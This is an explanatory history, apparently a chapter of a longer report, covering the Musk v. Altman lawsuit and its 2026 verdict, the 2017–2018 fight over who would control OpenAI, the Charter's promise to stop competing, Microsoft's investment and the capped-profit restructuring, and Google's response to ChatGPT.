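### The lawsuit and the argument over purpose

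Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed a federal one, *Musk v. Altman*, in August. He accused Altman, Brockman and the company of taking his donations for a charity and turning it into a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which he described to the jury as stealing a charity.

In an April 2026 court filing, OpenAI (2026) said that four of Musk's 26 original claims against it were still due for trial: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Only unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust went to the jury, along with a claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that one has no fair right to. Breach of charitable trust means using donations for something other than the donor's charitable purpose. Musk wanted any damages to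 go to OpenAI's charitable arm and the court to remove Altman from the board. An expert witness for Musk traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

Musk, who testified first, in late April, told the jury that he had helped found OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to DeepMind, which he described as profit-driven and closed. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman testified that he and the others founded it partly because they did not believe "any one person" should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

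The two answers are compatible, and documents from the time support both. Each man picked the version that helped him. Musk presents himself as the person who stood up to Google. Altman uses the founding principle against Musk, who, Altman and Brockman testified, had demanded control of OpenAI and then stopped funding it when they refused. Altman's first email, though, was about Google. His broader principle appears most clearly in the message that Sutskever and Brockman sent during the 2017 negotiations, when they were worried about Musk.

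The main dispute was over whether OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI denied that anyone had ever promised this. In its January 2026 account, it accused Musk of quoting selectively from notes of a September 2017 call. Musk's lawyers had quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the longer notes, Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that is also "B-corp or C-corp or something" (a B-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission). OpenAI was right that the quotation was selective, because the full sentence means nearly the opposite.

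The longer extracts from Brockman's private journal help OpenAI less. Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman as writing that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk, and the surrounding text does not change his meaning. OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms because they were worried about deceiving him. Even so, Brockman evidently thought in 2017 that Musk had some moral claim on the nonprofit.

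The evidence from 2015 on this question is mixed. Musk can point to Altman's "pure play" nonprofit, to the announcement and to the clause in the certificate that dedicates OpenAI's property to its charitable purposes. OpenAI can point out that three weeks before the launch, Musk himself suggested having a company alongside the nonprofit. The published emails from that year don't seem to contain any promise never to set up a for-profit company, and American law allows a nonprofit to own one. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the conditions on Musk's donations were too vague to create a charitable trust. The founders most likely meant to run a nonprofit and had not thought hard about what they would do if donations were not enough.

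### The verdict

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the case in Oakland. Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to her proposal to try liability before remedies and to use a jury that would only advise her. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims too late. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and immediately dismissed the claims, saying that substantial evidence supported the finding.

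Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he needed to show a breach that he could not reasonably have discovered before about August 2021. OpenAI argued that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it openly created its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to decide this herself because it was a question of fact, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jurors believed OpenAI's timeline and stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

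That finding is consistent with either side's story. Musk should have sued years earlier if Altman and Brockman wrongly took over a charity in 2019, and he never had a case if they did nothing wrong. The jury did not have to choose between these accounts, and it did not decide what the founders had promised each other in 2015.

Afterwards, both sides claimed more than the jury had found. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said the decision was substantive and that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". He had a point, in that the jurors evidently did not accept Musk's explanation of why he waited to sue, but they made no finding about OpenAI's mission. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", which is a fair complaint about how little it resolved. But he also said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which the jury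 had not found.

Even a verdict on the merits would not have tested the claim that OpenAI was founded as a counterweight to Google. Whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust depends on the terms of Musk's gifts and what the company did with them. A jury could decide that without considering whether Google had a near-monopoly or whether the founders were right to fear it. The trial was also a poor place to examine the founders' concern for safety, because Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the lawyers from presenting evidence about AI's dangers. She told them that a court might one day hold a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial", as Law360 reported. She also remarked, out of the jury's hearing, on the irony that Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

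### The appeal

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) describes only this announcement, despite the word "appeals" in its headline. A week later, his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case about competition law, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether Musk has formally filed the appeal.

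The unfinished part of the lawsuit may be one reason for the delay, because a losing party in an American federal court usually cannot appeal until every claim is resolved, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on the finished ones. Musk had also claimed that OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft broke antitrust law, and Gonzalez Rogers put those claims on hold in April 2025. On 1 July 2026 MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she had chosen another judge to mediate them. Nine days later Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider the claims, although Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, noted that Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical.

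Musk's case over the charity is likely to be confused with a separate appeal by his company xAI. In August xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, which would also hear any appeal by Musk, to revive a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of hiring xAI's engineers to obtain trade secrets. That lawsuit has nothing to do with OpenAI's founding. If Musk does appeal over the charity and wins, the judges would probably rule only that the question of timing was handled wrongly and send the case back to Oakland. A court would then still have to decide what Altman and Brockman owed him.

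## The fight over who would control OpenAI, 2017–2018

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had decided that it could not compete with Google as a charity. They spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company, and the talks broke down over how much of it Musk would control.

### The cost of competing

Sutskever's email of 12 July 2017, in which he estimated the size of Google's chip supply, was mainly a request for money. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The equipment would cost up to $12 million, and running the GPUs would cost another $5–6 million over the next year. Donors could cover that, but he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, up to a limit of $10 billion, which he thought was more than AGI would ultimately need.

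Sutskever reasoned that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. Researchers lose track of experiments that run much longer, so the size of the computer limits what they can discover. With ten times the computing power, they can try a model roughly ten times as demanding in the same time. Sutskever expected AI hardware to get ten times faster each year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he thought, a single overnight experiment might have a real chance of producing AGI if someone had found the right algorithm. The founders therefore believed that the AGI they were bargaining over could exist within a decade.

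Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". One way was to get exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras, which he said would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. If the plan had worked, OpenAI would have had the kind of lead it was founded to stop Google from having.

According to *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024), OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a nonprofit. The total, roughly $135 million, was a little over 1% of Sutskever's upper limit. Donors get no money back, and few people can give away a billion dollars. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that there was some appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments". In Brockman's notes of a November 2017 conversation, which OpenAI published, Musk complains that he had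 worked hard on Bill Gates, who never even visited the office. Musk also predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure.

That summer Altman also sought money from the US government. He told intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public funding to keep pace. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." This account comes from a *New Yorker* investigation quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*.

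The founders were less short of money for 2018 than for later years. Brockman wrote in November that they needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not speed up their work at that point. But even $150 million was more than OpenAI's donors gave in total.

### Musk's terms

Musk agreed that the structure had to change. After meeting him on 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it was maybe "another reason to change course". Brockman answered that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018, making AI and hardware, and eventually a government project. On 11 August, the night OpenAI's program beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota 2, Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for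 the next step.

The founders then had to divide up the company. In late August, Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, summarized Sutskever and Brockman's concerns for him. The two men would accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years if he put in enough time. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad" agreement that nobody would end up with absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

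On 4 September Zilis texted Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60% of the shares. Musk also said he had to be chief executive. According to OpenAI, he said on one call that he did not care about the shares personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. When they discussed who would succeed him, he reportedly talked about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court when it published the last two accounts, so they deserve less weight than his emails.

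Musk made his most detailed proposal in an email of 13 September. He would appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or, more likely, 16 people. At 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, the least he was comfortable with.

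Musk's plan had a flaw that the other founders do not mention in the published emails. All but one of the existing directors had to approve any new director, which meant six votes on a board of seven. If Musk's four appointees voted together, they could have blocked every new director and kept his majority, so his control would have been temporary only if he chose to give it up. He may not have intended this, since the rule also stopped him from filling the board with allies.

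On 15 September, Musk had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Musk meant it to be OpenAI's new form.

### "Honest Thoughts"

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms. On 20 September, they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but they had seen during the negotiation how much control mattered to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying he hated the job.

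Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual, and their resignations would no longer stop him. They shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

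The founders had objected to Google because one company might control AGI, whatever its leaders promised. The same objection applied to a company with Musk in charge, so Sutskever and Brockman could raise it without showing that he had bad intentions. Their argument is better than the one Musk's critics sometimes make.

They also doubted Altman, writing that they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgments because they didn't understand what he wanted. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. In the same email, they praised him for standing up to Musk when they had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had been driving their own decisions.

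Musk answered in nine minutes. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. They could do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise he would be "a fool" giving them free money to create a start-up. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later he told Zilis he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman and needed ten days away to think.

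Altman eventually became chief executive. According to the *New Yorker* extracts in thezvi, he privately agreed to resign if Sutskever and Brockman both asked him to. All three confirmed the agreement, although Brockman called it informal and said Altman had offered it himself. It would have given some protection against a dictator, but only if Altman kept his word. It also bypassed OpenAI's board, whose members were alarmed when they learned of it.

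Relations with Musk did not recover. In early October, Zilis passed on Musk's terms for continuing with the nonprofit: two more board seats for him, and promises from Sutskever and Brockman not to quit for a time or recruit its staff. They never agreed. On 6 November, Brockman wrote in his notes, "the true answer is that we want him out." The founders considered removing Musk from the board but didn't, partly because Sutskever thought it would be wrong.

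### Musk's forecast of failure

For a few weeks the founders thought they had solved the funding problem with an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens that they hoped would raise $10 billion. OpenAI says Musk supported the idea in mid-January 2018. By the end of the month both sides no longer favored it, and members of OpenAI's safety team had raised concerns.

On 31 January Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Without immediate and dramatic action, he said, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". As evidence, he forwarded Karpathy's count of conference papers, in which Google was far ahead of every university. Karpathy had called the count an imperfect measure, because some companies care less about publishing. Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. He thought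 the field had produced two major demonstrations of working systems in five years, one of them OpenAI's Dota program.

Brockman was right that the number of papers was a poor measure of OpenAI's chances. Karpathy made a stronger case in a second email that night. He wrote that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were about $250 million, excluding compute, and might have risen to half a billion dollars a year. Google's parent company had made about $20 billion in profit that year, so it could easily afford this. OpenAI was "burning cash", and by publishing its research it might even be helping Google for free. He thought a for-profit OpenAI could attract investors, but they might push it in the wrong direction, and building a product would take time away from research.

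He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, where he worked. OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla develop self-driving software faster, Tesla would sell many more vehicles, and the revenue would pay for AI research. He expected a working self-driving system in two or three years and saw no other way to reach Google's level of funding within a decade.

Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman the next morning, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". He added that even with Tesla, "the probability of being a counterweight to Google is small. It just isn't zero." He was therefore already describing the project as a "counterweight" eight years before he used the word in 2026, and before he had a lawsuit or an AI company of his own to defend.

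The Tesla plan would have given OpenAI a billion-dollar budget immediately, according to OpenAI, but its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Merging would also have made the control problem worse. Musk ran Tesla, and Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out in September that the company's duty to its shareholders could conflict with OpenAI's mission.

Musk announced that he was leaving OpenAI at a staff meeting on 20 February 2018. He told the staff to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla because only Tesla could get that much money.

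That December Altman told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. On 26 December Musk wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX, and ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

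### How the forecast turned out

Musk was right that OpenAI needed far more money. Microsoft eventually invested $13.8 billion and owned 27% of the company by early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever's estimate of the hardware bill now looks low. Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion a month to rent a single computing centre, which comes to $10 billion in eight months.

Musk was wrong about how soon OpenAI would need the money. Some $10 billion of Microsoft's investment came in 2023, after ChatGPT had launched, so Microsoft had put in at most $3.8 billion over the previous four years, an average of less than $1 billion a year. With that and smaller investors' contributions, OpenAI became a serious rival to Google. Musk also underestimated investors' interest, although Brockman had told him about it in January 2018. His forecast did allow for a dramatic change in resources, so OpenAI's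 success does not strictly refute it, but he evidently did not expect that change when he left.

These messages also make it harder to accept that Musk never meant to speed AI up. In 2018 he told OpenAI to spend billions of dollars a year racing Google and complained that it was too slow. He probably saw this as keeping Google in check.

### Temporary control or ownership

Musk says he wanted only temporary control of OpenAI, with a small for-profit arm to support the charity. OpenAI says he wanted to own the company and left when he couldn't. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes founders, not only Musk, who "quickly became consumed by power struggles".

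Musk's email of 13 September supports his claim that his control would be temporary. He wrote that it would change quickly and described a large board that could outvote him. He had also paid for most of OpenAI up to then, and the main investor in a new company normally has a strong say. Sutskever and Brockman had been willing to give him nearly full control for two or three years.

The claim about a small for-profit arm is much harder to believe. In the September call notes, Musk says that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form", which makes the charity sound like the minor part. If he hoped to get $80 billion for Mars from a stake of 50 to 60%, the company would have needed to be worth roughly $130–160 billion. By February he wanted to put OpenAI inside Tesla, a publicly traded company.

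OpenAI's version is closer to the documents than Musk's, but it makes the other founders look more principled than they were. Sutskever and Brockman objected only after weeks of negotiating over shares, and they said that money had distracted them. Altman also wanted to run the company. The founders had agreed in 2015 that no single person or company should control AGI, but they had not decided who would control OpenAI, and by the time they had to, each of them had a lot to gain.

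### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). Altman had sent Musk a draft a week before it was due out, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine."

In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a sensible answer to Bostrom's worry about close races, because if one laboratory drops out and helps, the leader has less need to hurry.

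The promise is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor shares its values and cares enough about safety. Its founders feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, so they might well have refused to help DeepMind, then the project most likely to build AGI first. OpenAI would also have to estimate the progress of a rival that keeps its best work secret. In the Charter, it also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it thought advocating safety alone would not be enough.

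Within about a year, a deal with Microsoft weakened the promise. Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, had made preserving it his first demand in the 2019 negotiations, according to the *New Yorker* extracts in thezvi. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a clause that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he said later. That seems too strong, since OpenAI could still have shut down its own project or lent its researchers to a rival. But Microsoft could now prevent a full merger, the most thorough way of keeping the promise.

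OpenAI kept citing the promise anyway. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) listed the clause among the safeguards that gave the company good incentives. The promise also survived the October 2025 restructuring, according to a comparison in the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's event page *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026) describes the company as still governed by its "original charter", and the text was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

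The promise formally stands, but OpenAI's leaders no longer talk as if it limits them. Altman (2026) leaves it out of *Our principles*, published that April. He expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In September he said that AI companies should put competition aside on safety and hinted at a pact between them (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On 30 November he and Brockman defended competition between companies as a way to prevent concentrated power in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which also proposes shared safety standards.

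Altman was blunter with his staff in October. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a meeting at which he discussed merging the main laboratories, although he preferred an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. He opposed letting one company get far enough ahead to stop all the others, but told the staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to coordinate. Under the Charter, however, OpenAI is supposed to stop competing if a suitable rival gets close to AGI first, even if no other company does.

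## Microsoft's money, ChatGPT and Google's response

A year after Musk left OpenAI, the remaining founders set up the for-profit company that they and Musk had failed to agree on. Microsoft put about $13 billion into it between 2019 and 2023. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's managers nearly panicked. People who believe OpenAI sped up AI usually have these events in mind.

### The capped-profit company

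On 11 March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money while the nonprofit stayed in control. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had decided to grow "much faster than we'd planned" and would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers.

Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, set at 100 for the first round, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. In an example from TechCrunch, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion in returns. Hardly any start-up investment returns that much, so the cap would have made little difference at an ordinary company. OpenAI's founders thought it would matter because they expected a successful OpenAI to create far more value than it owed to its investors and staff.

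OpenAI added some safeguards. The for-profit company's first legal duty was to the Charter. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

At that point OpenAI had about 100 staff and planned to work only on new technology, without selling anything. It hoped to figure out how to earn a return once it had created safe AGI. But in 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next). The founders had also repeated in the 2019 announcement that they wanted to avoid a competitive race, although they were raising billions of dollars to keep competing.

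### Microsoft's fear of Google

On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Bill Gates and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about OpenAI. The email became public five years later through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Most of its four pages are still blacked out.

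In the readable part of *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott admits that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to win games. He changed his mind when they turned the same infrastructure to language. Google had built a language model called BERT, and Microsoft tried to copy the larger version, which had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Although Microsoft had the design, it needed about six months to train the model because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Google had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on bigger ones. One of Microsoft's measures of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition"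 in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella replied the same day and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He called it a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month.

Scott's email is some of the best evidence that Google's lead was real, because he was writing privately about his own company's weakness. It also weakens the argument that any rich company could have caught up by buying chips. Microsoft had plenty of money, but Scott thought its deep learning teams were too small and would need time to learn how to work at scale. The email does not show that Google had a monopoly, because Scott listed OpenAI beside Google's two laboratories as an organisation whose ambition impressed him, and he was describing 2019, four years after OpenAI's founding.

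Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* sums up Microsoft's motive fairly, but the blacked-out pages may contain other motives. When Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit on 11 May 2026, he said the arrangement was commercial from the start. Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing early on and expected some publicity in return, according to Quartz (2026). Nadella also said that other potential investors had turned OpenAI down. That can only be true of very large sums, since Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation had invested by March 2019.

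Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. By the time it was preparing the 2023 investment, Nadella had started to worry about OpenAI as well as Google. In an internal email of April 2022, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft ended up the more powerful company.) He wrote this seven months before ChatGPT's release, so the idea of investing $10 billion did not come from ChatGPT's success, though that success may have made Microsoft more confident about it.

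Nadella told the court that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. So it took scarce computing power away from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported from the trial. Because some of OpenAI's gain was a loss for Microsoft's researchers, the $13 billion investment added less to the field as a whole than its size suggests.

### The end of the profit cap

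In a May 2025 letter explaining why he wanted to drop the cap, quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman wrote that it had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". By then there were several strong AI companies, so he was in effect saying that the danger OpenAI was founded to prevent had passed. Competition limits how much any one company can earn from AGI, but it does not send the profits to the public, which was the cap's other purpose.

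OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to pursue a stated mission as well as profit.

| | From March 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times for the first round | No cap |
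| Nonprofit's share | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares, and more if the price has risen over tenfold after 15 years |
| Control | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can replace the company's directors |

The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The new arrangement is better for the Foundation if OpenAI is very successful but falls short of its founders' 2019 hopes, because the shares have value whether or not anyone would have reached a cap. If OpenAI creates as much wealth as the founders hoped, the Foundation will probably receive extra shares on top of its 26%, but the caps would have given it nearly everything. Brockman also has a stake, which he acknowledged at the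 trial might be worth more than $20 billion, according to Axios.

The Foundation has strong formal control over the company, but almost the same people sit on both boards, so its directors would mostly have to overrule themselves to use it. The main exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and is only an observer on the company's board. OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. Under cross-examination, Nadella said he did not know of the nonprofit having any full-time employees before March 2026.

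Microsoft gave up some of its hold over OpenAI in return for uncapped profits. It lost the right to be asked first when OpenAI needed more computing power, though OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Microsoft would still receive roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue until outside experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI. In 2026 the companies loosened the partnership again. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, and the revenue payments reportedly stop at $38 billion.

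Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which it made out of fear of Google, has been very profitable. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told its board to expect a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, Microsoft's shares in the company alone were worth about $135 billion. Nadella pointed out in court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

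### Why Google held its chatbots back

By 2022 Google had most of what it needed to release something like ChatGPT. Its researchers had published the transformer in 2017, it designed its own chips, and it had built chatbots, including LaMDA, which it announced in 2021. But it had not opened any of them to the general public.

Google's leaders have given different reasons for this. Sergey Brin, who founded the company with Page, told a Stanford audience in December 2025 that Google had "for sure messed up". In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), he said the company did not take the transformer very seriously, invested too little in computing power to scale it up, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He said OpenAI "ran with it", helped by people who had left Google, such as Sutskever.

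Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, puts more weight on quality. He said in October 2025 that the company's chatbot still had many problems in late 2022 and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google, according to NDTV. He also thought Google had more "reputational risk" than OpenAI, as City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reported. That is plausible, because people trusted Google for correct answers and did not expect the same of a small laboratory.

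Hassabis said that if it had been up to him, AI would have stayed "in the lab for longer" while researchers did more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and perhaps cured cancer. Dubach quotes the remark in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*.

At the search trial in 2023, Google executives testified that they had moved slowly because AI was powerful and dangerous. The Justice Department argued instead that Google was far ahead in generative AI and had chosen to hold it back (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Google did have a commercial reason to hesitate. It earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and someone who gets a direct answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on them.

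Probably all of these reasons played a part. Brin's account deserves the most weight because he was admitting a mistake, while Pichai and the executives at the trial were defending decisions. It is compatible with Scott's email, in which Google looks frighteningly far ahead in 2019, because Google could be years ahead of Microsoft and still be doing much less than it was capable of. Brin's account is the best support in the episode for the idea that a counterweight would make Google go faster.

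Google was not alone in waiting. Anthropic had also built a chatbot by the summer of 2022 and kept it private.

### Altman's email about newcomers

On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that anyone could run on an ordinary computer. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI, a young company, had just released a popular image generator that anyone could download. Altman wrote that releasing the model would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Musk's lawsuit brought the email to light, and Willison published the passage in July 2026.

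Investors in a new AI company are betting that it can charge for its models. If a well-known laboratory gives away a model that is just as good, the new company has nothing to sell, and investors stay away. OpenAI would lose little by doing this, because GPT-3 was already two years old and OpenAI had better models.

Altman was now proposing to share technology to make it harder for smaller groups to start, whereas in 2015 the founders had wanted to help such groups keep up with the leader. Fewer competitors might mean a less hurried race, which would be a safety reason for his proposal, but he does not mention safety in the passage. OpenAI had also long worried about careless people getting hold of powerful models, and giving a model to everyone would not keep it from them.

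The email is only one passage from a longer discussion, and OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time. It next released an open language model in August 2025. Still, the message suggests that once a laboratory founded to balance a leader has caught up, its interests change, and it will probably treat newcomers much as the leader treated it. OpenAI needed Google to have a strong rival, but it did not need a third or fourth company competing for the same researchers, chips and investors.

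OpenAI made new AI efforts much easier to fund when it released ChatGPT. Investors looked for other companies that could build something similar, and Musk started his own within eight months.

### ChatGPT and the "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its success surprised OpenAI and Microsoft as well as Google, according to The Decoder. Hassabis responded, "This is war", Fortune reported in a 2026 profile of him.

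About three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the *New York Times* reported a "code red" at Google. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) explained the fear that people would put their questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine. In many accounts, Pichai declared the code red himself. According to Fortune (2023), he later said that he had not used the phrase himself, but he did not deny that somebody had.

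The name matters less than what Google did:

- Pichai held a series of meetings on AI strategy in December. Page and Brin, who had left daily management years earlier, came back to help, according to Tabahriti, in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.
- Managers ordered teams to put generative AI into every major product with more than a billion users within a few months. Google also planned to launch more than 20 AI products in 2023.
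- On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard, which it opened to the public in March. It later renamed it Gemini.
- In April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

Google clearly rushed Bard, announcing it a day before Microsoft presented a version of its search engine, Bing, built on OpenAI's technology. In Google's advertisement, Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb telescope, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Pichai says he had been trying to avoid this kind of embarrassment.

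Microsoft tried to increase the pressure on Google. That February, Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. By April, Samsung was reportedly considering making Bing the default search engine on its phones, which put at risk Google's contract, worth about $3 billion a year.

The merger was the most lasting of these changes. For nine years Google had kept two strong laboratories that often worked separately. Now it had one, led by Hassabis, whom OpenAI's founders had feared as a possible AGI dictator. OpenAI had given Google a strong competitor, but in doing so it helped to concentrate AI research inside Google. Hassabis led the laboratory until August 2026, when he gave up the chief executive's job to become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, reports directly to Pichai, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines,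 and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

Google has since put pressure on OpenAI too. In December 2025 Altman declared his own code red because Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). By August 2026 Google was behind again. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and one Google engineer described working 60-hour weeks to catch up.

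### Did ChatGPT force the pace?

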